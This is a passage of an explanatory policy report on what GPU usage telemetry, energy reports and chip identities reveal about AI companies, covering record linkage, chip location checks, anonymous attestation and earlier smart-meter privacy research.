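An operator can compare the chips a customer has paid for with the chips it uses. If a customer reserves 10,000 GPUs and 4,000 of them have no program loaded for a month, the unused chips cost the customer about $5.8 million at an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour. The operator might conclude that demand for the customer's product is weak, or that the customer reserved too many chips. It could use that knowledge when negotiating the contract's renewal, and a rival or lender would also find it useful.

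A chip shortage can produce the same pattern. In late 2023 some developers waited months to rent accelerators from the major clouds, and a company that expects such a wait has good reason to keep chips it doesn't need yet. FTC staff quoted an internal document in which a cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and referred to "hoarding behavior". During a shortage, idle chips might belong to a customer that expects strong demand.

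A contract that commits a customer to a level of spending may also lead it to reserve chips earlier than it otherwise would. Anthropic's 2023 agreement with Amazon, for example, reportedly committed Anthropic to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Other customers keep spare machines in case of failures, or wait between runs while engineers prepare data.

The length and timing of an idle period help narrow down its cause. Chips that serve users are often quiet at night, but a cluster that sits empty for three months needs another explanation. Telemetry cannot show whether the cause is a lack of customers, money, data or staff.

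### A change of supplier

If a customer's use of NVIDIA GPUs falls while its use of Amazon's Trainium chips rises, it may be changing supplier. The operator knows which hardware each customer rents, so it can see both changes. NVIDIA would see only the drop in use of its own chips. It could not tell from Fleet Intelligence whether the customer had switched to another maker's chips, moved to a cloud that does not run the tool, or had less work to do.

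The type of chip can also identify the customer's cloud provider. In January 2025, Amazon and Google offered the AI chips they design only through their own clouds, so a developer that adopted Google's TPUs also became a Google Cloud customer. That inference fails once a chip maker lets other operators install its chips.

A move between chips may be temporary or partial. Some companies train on one type and run inference on another, test a second supplier to get a better price from the first, or use whatever is available. Switching also takes time, because the software that controls AI chips often works with only one maker's chips, as NVIDIA's CUDA and Amazon's Neuron do. A customer has to rewrite and test some of its code before switching, and small trial jobs on a new chip might give an operator months of warning of the move.

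In one documented case, outsiders used published code, not telemetry, to date a customer's change of cloud supplier. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure. FTC staff found a December 2020 change to OpenAI's public code described as "move to azure", which suggested that the migration was still going on 17 months after the agreement. An operator watching OpenAI's machines could presumably have followed the move in much more detail.

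Such knowledge is valuable to companies that both design and rent out chips. At least one cloud company in the study saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

### What cloud companies remove from public traces

Cloud companies have to decide which of these facts are sensitive when they publish records from their own clusters. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (Reiss and Hellerstein, 2012) describes how Google made that decision. Google wanted outside researchers to work on the problems of running very large systems, but no university had one of similar size. Google could give researchers records of real work instead, but publishing them might disclose confidential or proprietary information. Reiss and Hellerstein cite the Netflix Prize as a warning. Netflix published film ratings without subscribers' names for a research contest,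 and researchers matched some of the ratings to named people.

Google disguised the sensitive fields but kept the relationships that researchers needed, an approach the paper calls "systematic obfuscation". The published trace covered about a month of work on more than 10,000 machines. Its documentation describes three main transformations.

| Transformation | Where Google used it | What it hides | What a reader can still see |
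|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing text with a code | Names of users and jobs; type of machine | Who did the work, for which product, on whose hardware | Which jobs belong to the same user, because a name always gets the same code |
| Rescaling | Amounts of processing power and memory | The real size of the machines and of the cluster's capacity | Ratios: a machine with half the memory of the largest one appears as 0.5 |
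| Replacing values with their rank | Some machine attributes, such as clock speed or software version | The values themselves | Their order, for example which version is newer |

These changes hide suppliers well, because they replace the maker of each machine with a meaningless code. They are much less effective at hiding changes in demand. If a job's processor use rises from 0.2 to 0.4, a reader can tell that it doubled, but not the actual amount. The trace also keeps each job's start and stop times, so long runs and daily cycles remain visible. The mixture of work on the cluster gave Google some protection, because a reader cannot easily tell which product a coded job belongs to.

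More recent traces differ in what they remove. Google's 2019 trace covers eight clusters and disguises names and machine sizes in much the same way, but its documentation gives each cluster's time zone, so readers don't have to work out the location from the daily cycle. Alibaba's 2020 trace of GPU jobs hides the names of users and jobs but identifies many of the chips by model, including NVIDIA's T4 and V100, which Alibaba evidently did not consider secret. Microsoft's 2023 traces of requests to language models on Azure disclose the least. They list each request's arrival time and its number of input and output tokens, with nothing about the customer or the hardware.

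All of these traces retain timing data because researchers need it to study scheduling. Pal et al. (2024) describe the same tension between usefulness and secrecy in more detailed records of what a program does as it runs, and note a growing trend towards publishing records from real applications.

Fleet Intelligence sends NVIDIA many of the details that Google disguised in its public trace, such as memory sizes and hardware versions. A contract can limit what NVIDIA does with the data, which isn't possible with a trace that anyone can download. Still, Google's decision to disguise these details shows that a large cloud company considered similar facts about its own machines commercially sensitive.

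### When the recipient has a stake in the market

Disclosure is riskier for a customer when the company holding its usage records can profit from them, as the large cloud providers often can. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing capacity to AI developers, build their own models, and sell both their own and other companies' models to business customers. An operator that sees demand rising for small, fast models could build one to compete with its customers.

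Investment creates a different motive. By January 2025, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. An investor gains when its partner does well, so it might be tempted to use what it learns about another tenant to help the partner. It could also give the partner priority access to scarce chips.

Chip makers may have similar conflicts of interest. NVIDIA publishes its own Nemotron models, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and sells chips to most of their competitors. If it knew that one customer's chips were idle and another's were fully used, it could use that information to adjust its prices or decide whose order to fill first.

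A motive to exploit tenants' records is not evidence that a cloud operator has done so. An operator that exploited them would risk losing tenants, and one that has invested in a tenant has good reason to protect that company's secrets. Contracts may also forbid such use, or bar teams that build competing products from seeing the data. But tenants usually can't check whether an operator has misused their records, because using them to time a launch or set a price would leave no trace on the tenants' machines.

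The FTC study is useful because the agency could compel companies to hand over internal documents. Staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to technical and business information that others might not have, including how developers build models, the developers' finances, and their customer usage and revenue. At least one partnership contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance information. Staff added that cloud companies may also learn about AI customers by monitoring and analysing their use of the service, citing usage metrics as an example.

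At least one cloud company used data on how often customers chose its own models over other developers' models to make business decisions. This kind of access extends well beyond the partners, since Microsoft's catalogue alone contained nearly 1,700 models in 2024. Documents from another company mention the risk that cloud partners would be "cloning" a developer's research.

The study covered only three partnerships and used company documents dating no later than September 2024. Staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The study's main examples concern customer numbers, revenue and requests to models. They show that cloud companies value information about their customers' business, but not that an operator obtained it from power or utilization readings.

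FTC chair Lina Khan said at the time that such partnerships could "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". Commissioner Andrew Ferguson agreed with the report in part and dissented in part. He became chair three days later, after the change of administration. In August 2025, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (Troutman, 2025), from a law firm, cited Ferguson's statement and described the report's significance as uncertain. The FTC's October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic sought records on a different subject, safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

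European regulators may soon have a more direct rule to apply. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers, from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them, including data the gatekeeper can infer from their commercial activity. In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be gatekeepers, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026).

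The Commission's final decision has taken longer than expected. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) described a draft decision in October, but the Commission had still not announced a final one by 6 December, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026). If designated, the companies would have six months to comply. The Commission or a court might then have to decide whether GPU readings count as data that a tenant generates by using the service. The designations would not cover NVIDIA's telemetry service.

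### The cryptocurrency miners' dispute

Electricity use is the only measurement in this field that has led to a lawsuit over business secrets. In January 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) ordered cryptocurrency miners to complete an emergency survey. Mining companies in Texas would have to report their energy use for the first time (KERA News, 2024), and the survey also asked about their energy suppliers (Blockworks).

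Bitcoin miners had good reason to see these figures as sensitive. Their machines guess at the answer to a puzzle, and a miner's share of all the guesses determines its expected share of new coins. A mine that draws 100 megawatts and uses 20 joules per trillion guesses makes about 5 million trillion guesses a second. A competitor could compare that with the network's total, which anyone can estimate, to work out the mine's income. If the competitor also knew the mine's electricity price, it could estimate the profit.

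The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry association, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on 22 February 2024, arguing that the survey would cause immediate and irreparable harm by forcing miners to hand over "confidential, sensitive and proprietary information". The council also objected to EIA's promise to publish sensitive business information and to the criminal penalties for miners who refused to answer, according to Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024).

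US agencies normally have to give the public notice of a new survey and time to comment. EIA had obtained emergency permission to skip that step, and the plaintiffs' main legal argument was that it had not shown that waiting would harm the public. NCLA, which represented them, sets out the argument in *Texas Blockchain Council, et al. v. Department of Energy, et al*.

Environmental groups defended the survey. The Sierra Club (2024) argued that mining had grown dramatically in states such as Texas and Georgia without any reporting standards, so utilities and grid operators lacked the information they needed to plan.

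The miners won a 14-day delay, then a settlement on 1 March, eight days after suing. Fortune (2024) reported that EIA agreed to withdraw the survey. The agency also had to destroy any answers it had already received and keep them confidential until then, according to Gray Reed, the miners' law firm. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) called the terms very favourable to the plaintiffs. Because the parties settled, the court made no final ruling on whether a company's electricity use is a business secret.

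The miners' argument would be weaker for an AI company, because nobody can calculate an AI developer's income from its electricity use. The same energy might go into a popular product or a failed experiment.

### Confidentiality of data-centre energy reports

EIA has been more cautious with data centres. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilot studies, for which it had identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). The questions cover electricity consumption, cooling and servers. The next month, EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that the answers would not become official statistics but that it could use them in public reports (EIA, 2026).

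The agency proposed a permanent annual survey on 27 November 2026, this time with a public comment period that runs until 26 January 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover data centres of one megawatt or more and have about 1,400 respondents. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that the survey would start in 2027 and that Congress passed an act on 1 December requiring EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, an existing survey of the electricity industry.

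How well the answers are protected will depend on how EIA classifies them. EIA already keeps some respondents' individual records confidential and uses security agreements to control outside researchers' access to them. Regional totals would disclose little about any one company, but figures for a single-tenant building would effectively be that tenant's figures.

The EU's energy-efficiency law requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to publish certain information, except where the law protects business secrets. Under rules adopted in 2024, operators also report to a European database. The Commission publishes totals for countries and for the EU, but the rules keep each data centre's figures confidential because disclosure could harm the operator's commercial interests.

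An annual figure would hide most of the patterns described above. Suppose a building holds the 8,192 chips from the earlier example, which draw 8.1 megawatts during a 60-day training run and 1.9 megawatts while idle for the rest of the year. They use about 25,600 megawatt-hours over the year, an average of 2.9 megawatts. Nobody could tell from that total when the run took place. But a reader who also knew that the chips draw 8.1 megawatts when busy could calculate that the average was only 36% of that level, and might suspect that many of them had been idle.

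ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a policy proposal, calls on Congress to make data centres report their electricity use separately for training and inference. The proposal aims to improve public estimates of AI's energy use, which range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours for one query to a language model. If a data centre's only tenant were an AI developer, these reports would also show how much of the developer's computing there goes into new models and how much into serving existing users.

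## Linking usage records to named customers

A finding about a training run has little commercial value until someone learns which company ran it. Someone can link a usage record to a named customer through an identifier stored in it, a cryptographic key that ties it to other records, or a pattern of use that fits only one company. Deleting names and serial numbers doesn't prevent linking by key or by pattern of use.

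### Identifiers in the record

Fleet Intelligence sends a description of each machine along with its readings. The table shows the main identifiers in NVIDIA's list of machine metadata.

| Identifier | NVIDIA's reason for collecting it | How it could lead to a company |
|---|---|---|
| GPU serial number | Warranty claims, returns and inventory | Sales and repair records |
| Unique ID of each GPU | Matching readings to a GPU over its life | Any other record with the same ID |
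| Machine ID, which survives restarts | Tracking and managing equipment | Any other record with the same ID |
| Disk serial number | Inventory and replacement | Purchase records |
| Hostname (the machine's name on its network) | Finding the machine in logs | The name may include a customer or project |
| Public IP address | Tracing and auditing outside access | Public registries list who holds each block of addresses |
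| Private IP address | Grouping machines on the same internal network | Shows which machines belong together |
| MAC address (the network card's own number) | Mapping the network; inventory | Equipment records |

Most usage records identify hardware, so linking them to a named company requires other records. Sales records link a chip's serial number to its buyer. For a rented chip, the buyer is the cloud operator or whoever supplied the chip to the operator. The operator's rental records then show which customer was renting the machine when the usage was recorded. Someone with only the sales records could identify the cloud operator but not its customer.

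NVIDIA can link usage records to customers more directly through their accounts. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, people log in through an NVIDIA account, choose their organisation and team, and create a token to enrol each machine. NVIDIA can therefore connect a machine's records with an organisation even if the records don't name it. That organisation is the tenant if the tenant enrols its own machines, but the neocloud if the neocloud enrols them to meet NVIDIA's new requirement.

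Operators can also add labels. A "compute zone" groups machines by place, such as a data centre or country, a "node group" contains similar machines, and operators can use tags for anything. A tag containing a tenant's name would identify the tenant to NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the agent now supplies the zone and group. The operator sets both during installation, so the zone doesn't independently confirm where the machine is.

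The machine metadata has no field for a job or user name, but an operator's scheduler records both. A job name like "chat-v5-pretrain" would reveal the product and the stage of work without a classifier.

### Keys that link records

A chip can identify itself with a digital signature. It produces the signature with a private key that stays inside the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, co-written by a company that sells location checks, describes how this works on advanced AI chips. A verifier sends a challenge, and the chip signs it with its private key, which no other chip has. A valid signature shows that the answer came from a genuine chip rather than software imitating one.

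Fleet Intelligence's agent runs a daily integrity check by collecting GPU measurements signed with certificates stored on the device, which a separate NVIDIA service compares with the expected values. NVIDIA supports this check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. NVIDIA describes signing the integrity evidence but not the minute-by-minute readings, which include serial numbers. The secure meters proposed for regulators would probably have to sign the usage figures, since an unsigned count would be easy to falsify.

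A permanent signing key links a chip's usage records even when each record contains almost nothing. Suppose a meter signs its chip's total operations each day, and the records contain no names, serial numbers or addresses. The same public key verifies all 365 records from a year, so a reader knows that they come from one chip. If a repair ticket or court filing connects any one of them to a company, the reader can attribute the other 364 to that company too, unless the chip changed hands during the year. Records in Google's public trace could be linked in the same way, because each user kept one code throughout. Google could assign new codes in its next trace, but nobody can replace a key built permanently into a chip.

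Removing the key may not make a chip unrecognisable. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and they propose recognising GPUs by "hardware fingerprints" instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Large fleets are much harder, because 100,000 GPUs form about 5 billion pairs that the fingerprints must tell apart.

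Ordinary counters can link records too. NVIDIA collects the time each machine last started, to the second, and a lifetime count of memory errors. A chip with 4,117 errors on Monday is probably the one with 4,119 on Tuesday, although the many chips with few or no errors would be hard to tell apart. The running energy total is more distinctive. A chip limited to 700 watts can add at most 42 million millijoules a minute, so someone comparing two consecutive sets of anonymous records can rule out most matches.

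### How precisely a chip can be located

A signed identity also helps estimate a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual approach. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

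In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. It could be in Singapore but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away and would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply. Indirect cables and busy equipment add delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be. Measurements from several servers narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap.

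Reuters described NVIDIA's location verification software in December 2025, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The software would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers to estimate a chip's location. An NVIDIA official said its accuracy would be comparable to that of other internet-based services, which doesn't specify a distance. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the released tool combines the delay with telemetry and other technical measurements. NVIDIA's announcement of the November requirement mentions location but gives no method or margin of error.

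Published accuracy figures are for delay-based location checks in general. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 kilometres), enough to identify the country almost every time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best-case figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Accuracy depends partly on the number of landmark servers, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could cover the world well.

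An error of 20 miles is enough to hide a customer in northern Virginia, where many data centres stand close together. In a remote part of Norway, the same margin of error might cover only one data centre, and if it has a single tenant, the location identifies the company. A delay measurement by itself cannot show who is renting a chip. It may also add little for customers of Fleet Intelligence, because the machine's public IP address and zone label often already give its approximate location.

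Export officials mostly need to know whether a chip is in a permitted country, not its exact position. The IETF draft standard *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* proposes a way to prove that a computing job is inside an approved zone without disclosing its coordinates. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it.

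### When the pattern gives a company away

A reader can link a record to one company even if the record contains no identifier. Suppose an agency publishes a record, without the customer's name, of a training run on about 16,000 GPUs in Norway that began in March. A reader has used press releases and planning applications to list six companies (invented for this example) that train large models.

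| Company | GPUs in its cluster | Country | Start of its run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16,000 | Norway | January |
| B | 16,000 | Norway | March |
| C | 4,000 | Norway | March |
| D | 16,000 | Sweden | March |
| E | 16,000 | Malaysia | June |
| F | 2,000 | Norway | June |

The cluster size fits four of the six companies, the country fits four, and the month fits three. Any two of these facts together leave two candidates, and all three leave only B. Anyone reading the record can then attach B's name to everything else in it, such as how long the run lasted and how often it failed.

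The largest customers, which have the most valuable secrets, are the easiest to identify. Suppose there are 200 large clusters in the world, of which 10% are about B's size, 5% are in Norway and 8% started a run in March. If these facts are independent, the expected number of other clusters that match on all three is 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.08, so B would probably be the only match. For a customer with one eight-GPU machine, there might be 20,000 others, 30% of them the same size. With the same percentages for location and start date, about 24 would match by chance.

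A reliable match requires a complete list of candidates and accurate information about each one. If a seventh company had an undisclosed cluster in Norway that was similar and also started in March, the records would fit both companies equally well, and a reader who chose B would be wrong half the time. The reader could also rule out the right company by relying on public figures for cluster size, which are often rounded or describe planned rather than installed chips.

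Public events can also identify a record. Many online services publish the times of their outages, so if an anonymous trace of inference load drops to almost nothing during a 45-minute outage that one company reported, the trace may be that company's. If one trace in 100 happens to drop during any given outage, only about one in 10,000 would happen to drop during two unrelated outages. Launches can help identify a trace too, since load may jump within minutes of a public announcement. An outage of a whole cloud is less useful because it interrupts many tenants at once. These rates are only illustrative, because researchers have studied this kind of matching more closely in household electricity records than in accelerator telemetry.

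A similar risk may apply to the "anonymous signals" about faults that NVIDIA collects along with "other metadata". The company doesn't explain how it makes them anonymous. It might delete the customer's name, replace each serial number with a code, or combine many customers' records into totals. Totals would protect customers fairly well. If each chip kept a fixed code, someone could match a well-known failure to its record and use the code to find the rest of that chip's history, much as they could with a permanent key.

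### Objections to traceable chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced that it was investigating NVIDIA because it suspected that the H20, an AI chip sold in China, might contain features that could track its location or shut it down. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reports that NVIDIA replied within days that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware. The company argued that such features would give hackers a way in. It rejected comparisons with phone-finding apps because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

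The distinction between hardware and software tracking allows for Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA described four months later as optional software, though it will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the United States. A government worried about foreign tracking may care more about who receives the data than whether the tracking is in hardware or software. Export Compliance Daily reports that some technology policy experts criticized a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips, warning that customers would have serious privacy concerns and that more intrusive controls on the chip might follow.

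Intel had a similar dispute in 1999 over the Pentium III, a processor for personal computers. Each chip had a unique 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel said this would make online commerce safer and help companies keep track of their computers. Privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters, called for a boycott that January. They feared that websites would use the number to link a person's activities, even though it contained no information about the owner. If a shop knew a customer's name and serial number, any other site that read the same number could learn the name from the shop.

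Intel responded with a program that let users switch the number off. In February 1999 the German computer magazine *c't* reported that other software could switch it back on without the user's knowledge. Intel left the feature out of its next generation of processors.

The comparison with accelerators is imperfect because an operator chooses to install NVIDIA's agent, whereas websites might have read the Pentium III's number without asking. A data centre would also need serial numbers for repairs even without the agent. The tenant's position is closer to that of the PC owner in 1999, since the tenant may have no say in whether the operator runs the agent.

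### Proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

Cryptographers have a way to keep the useful part of a chip's signature, the proof that it is genuine, without revealing which chip signed. Chaum and van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. Any member of a group can sign, and one public key verifies all their signatures. In the original design, an authority could still identify the signer in a dispute. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004) removed that power in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, a scheme for the security chips in personal computers. Intel later developed a version called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). The schemes have four main steps:

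1. **Joining.** The chip creates a secret number and never discloses it. It proves once to the issuer, usually the chip maker, that it is genuine. The issuer then signs a disguised form of the secret, which gives the chip a membership credential.
2. **Signing.** When the chip signs a record, it adds a zero-knowledge proof that it has a secret and a valid credential for it. It uses fresh random numbers each time, so two signatures from the same chip look unrelated.
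3. **Checking.** An auditor checks the proof with the group's public key. A valid proof shows that some genuine chip signed the record, but even the issuer cannot tell which one.
4. **Revoking.** If someone extracts a chip's secret and it becomes known, auditors can test signatures against it and reject those that match. EPID can also block the source of a suspicious signature whose secret is unknown, by requiring every chip to prove that it did not make that signature.

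The drawback is that an auditor can no longer follow one chip over time. Suppose an exporter sold 1,000 chips to a company in Malaysia in January, and in June the auditor receives 1,000 valid signatures from there. Each signature came from a genuine chip, but that chip may not have been part of that sale. The auditor also cannot tell how many chips signed, because one chip could have produced all 1,000.

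Direct anonymous attestation includes a compromise that still lets an auditor count distinct chips. The auditor chooses a label for each audit, and every chip combines that label with its own secret to produce a pseudonym. In a toy version, the label is a number, which the chip raises to the power of its secret. The pseudonym is the remainder after dividing the result by 23. If January's label is 2, a chip with the secret 6 calculates 2⁶ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. A chip with the secret 5 gets 9. A chip that answers twice in January gives the same pseudonym both times, so the auditor counts it only once. In June, when the label is 3, the same two chips get the pseudonyms 16 and 13.

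With numbers this small, an auditor could try every possible secret and match the pseudonyms. Real systems use numbers far too large for that, so the auditor can establish that 1,000 different chips answered in June, but not whether they are the same chips that answered in January. If the auditor used the same label for both audits, the pseudonyms would match, and it could trace each chip for as long as it kept that label, though without learning the chip's serial number.

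Group signatures hide only which chip signed a record. A record that also contains a public IP address, or describes the only 16,000-GPU cluster in Norway, is as easy to link to a customer as it would be without a group signature. Small groups also offer little protection, because if all 500 chips in a group belong to one company, a signature from that group identifies the company.

Flaws in the software can also undo the anonymity. Dall, De Micheli and colleagues (2018) found in *CacheQuote* that Intel's implementation of EPID leaked information through a side channel in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. The service that checked the signatures could have used the leak to tell which ones came from the same machine.

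Intel shut down its EPID-based checking service for server processors in April 2025. The replacement gives each machine its own certified key, so signatures from one machine can again be linked to each other. This matters more to a tenant whose usage records go to a chip maker or regulator than to an operator checking its own servers.

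## What smart electricity meters showed

Households faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. A smart meter records a home's electricity use at regular intervals and sends the readings to the electricity company. Like usage telemetry, the readings don't directly describe what anyone is doing, but researchers have used them to work out which appliances are running, whether anyone is at home and, under favourable conditions, which film is on television. Courts and legislatures have since had to decide who may collect the readings, how often and for what purpose.

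### Finding appliances in a home's total power

Load monitoring means working out which appliances are running from a building's total electricity draw. George Hart, an electrical engineer then at MIT, developed the method in the 1980s with support from the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities. Utilities wanted to know how much electricity refrigerators, water heaters and other appliances used in real homes, and until then they had to install a sensor on each one. Hart's monitor measures the total draw where the supply enters the house, and software works out which appliances are running.

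The method relies on the jump in total power when an appliance switches on and the equal drop when it switches off. The made-up readings below are for a home that otherwise draws about 120 watts.

| Time | Watts before | Watts after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 120 | 370 | +250 |
| 18:04 | 370 | 1,372 | +1,002 |
| 18:09 | 1,372 | 374 | −998 |
| 18:15 | 374 | 122 | −252 |
| 18:40 | 122 | 370 | +248 |
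| 18:55 | 370 | 121 | −249 |

The software processes these changes in four steps:

1. **Detecting steps.** It looks for moments when power moves quickly from one steady level to another. Here it finds six.
2. **Clustering.** It groups changes of similar size, ignoring the sign. Four are close to 250 watts and two are close to 1,000.
3. **Pairing.** It matches each rise with the next fall in the same group. The 250-watt appliance ran from 18:00 to 18:15 and from 18:40 to 18:55, and the 1,000-watt appliance ran from 18:04 to 18:09.
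4. **Naming.** It compares each appliance's power and timing with those of known types. An appliance that draws 250 watts and switches on and off day and night is probably a refrigerator. One that draws 1,000 watts for five minutes may be a hair dryer.

The software can then calculate how much energy each appliance used. The refrigerator ran for 30 minutes at 250 watts, so it used 125 watt-hours, and the hair dryer used about 83.

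Two appliances may draw the same power, so Hart also measured reactive power, which flows back and forth between the supply and an appliance without doing useful work. Motors cause far more of it than heating elements do. The refrigerator in Hart's *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* draws 250 watts and 200 units of reactive power, whereas a hair dryer might draw 1,000 watts and only 25 units. Timing can also distinguish appliances. An electric stove keeps a burner at medium heat by switching it fully on and off every few seconds, while an oven's thermostat switches the heat on and off every few minutes.

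Some appliances are harder to detect. A washing machine uses different power levels for filling, rinsing and spinning, so the software needs a model of how the machine moves between them. Dimmers and variable-speed tools change power smoothly and produce no clear steps, and appliances that never switch off produce no steps at all.

In tests in three homes, Hart's prototype identified more than 20 kinds of appliance. It caught 75% to 90% of the times appliances switched on or off, not counting any appliance it failed to identify. Researchers have since tried many other techniques. *Private Memoirs of IoT Devices* (Chen, Bovornkeeratiroj et al., 2018) compared a technique that starts with a detailed model of each appliance to one that learns the models from data. Both tracked a clothes dryer well, but the first was much better with smaller loads such as a toaster.

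### Hart's 1989 warning

Hart realised early on that the monitor could be used for surveillance. In one test home, the records suggested that someone regularly took a shower at noon, and the residents confirmed it. In another, Hart could tell when the residents had made their heated water bed, because the heater ran for shorter periods when blankets covered it.

In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989), Hart listed ways that others might use such records. Police could check a suspect's alibi or look for a dissident's printing press. A burglar could wait until the residents were out. Utilities could sell advertisers lists of homes that lacked a particular appliance. Hart was especially worried about what sociologists had called "routinized discovery", in which a computer searches everyone's records and finds a crime and a suspect at the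 same time, whereas police normally learn of a crime first and then look for a suspect. Critics argued that automatic searches forced people to prove their innocence.

Hart called for laws making electricity use as private as a telephone conversation. Monitoring would require written consent and serve only research on electricity use, with a possible exception for police who had a warrant. But Hart doubted that consent would be enough, because most customers would not understand how much the data could reveal. Most of the engineers Hart consulted saw no danger. They suggested passwords and encryption, which protect records from outsiders but not from the company that collects them.

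### Identifying films from two-second readings

*Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known experiment on smart meters, which took place in a private home in Germany in 2011. A commercial meter took a reading every two seconds. The household's LCD television dimmed its backlight during dark scenes to improve contrast, so it drew about 70 watts more for a white picture than for a black one.

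The researchers predicted the television's power draw from the film itself. They measured the average brightness of each frame on a scale from 0 to 255. Above a certain brightness, *b*<sub>min</sub>, the backlight was already at full power. For a frame of brightness *b*, the predicted power *m*, on a scale from 0 to 1, was therefore

*m* = *b* / *b*<sub>min</sub> if *b* is at most *b*<sub>min</sub>, and *m* = 1 otherwise

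They then averaged the predictions over each two-second interval (50 frames). If *b*<sub>min</sub> is 40, and half the frames have a brightness of 10 and the other half 100, the predictions are 0.25 and 1, which average 0.625. This television would then be predicted to draw about 44 watts more than it does for a black screen.

The researchers compared 150 predictions with 150 meter readings for five minutes of film. They measured the match by correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no such relationship. The correlations for the opening minutes of two films and a television episode were 0.93, 0.94 and 0.98, with only lights and standby devices also running in the home.

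Finding an unknown film is harder than confirming a known one. The researchers searched a collection of 653 video files and counted a correlation above 0.85 as a possible match. A light bulb switching on can resemble a film that goes from a long dark scene to a long bright one, so they discarded segments in which power stayed mostly at two levels. This also removed about half the correct matches. Greveler and colleagues write that their preferred settings identified 11 of 12 film segments with one false match, but their table gives 8 of 12 with no false matches. All 12 segments had already passed part of the filter.

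The type of television also mattered. The researchers tried three films and one television show on six sets, and the correlation was high enough for identification in 15 of the 24 combinations. These included all four combinations on a plasma set but none on a Sony LCD set. Cinema films were usually easy to identify, whereas news and talk shows were often impossible to identify because their brightness hardly changes. Live television should be easier because an observer needs to compare only a few dozen channels and already knows the time of each broadcast.

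Other appliances caused many false matches. With four people living in the home, the search produced 35.5 false matches a day. A person could easily dismiss these, for example because the power had changed by thousands of watts. The researchers found that they could also remove them automatically by requiring two matching segments from the same film, the right time apart.

In *Forensic Content Detection through Power Consumption*, Greveler, Justus and Loehr tested this rule for a month with 148 films divided into 3,414 segments. One film lasted 151 minutes and had 30 segments, of which 14 matched correctly. The search also returned 89 false matches, so the software identified the film by the spacing between matches. *American Pie* had only two correct matches, the minimum. A few films that nobody had played also passed the test during the month, partly because some segments resembled ordinary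 household activity. One such segment matched 2,510 times. Greveler and colleagues proposed ignoring segments that match too often, but they developed this fix using the same data that revealed the problem. They write in one place that the software identified most of the films, and in another that it identified all of them.

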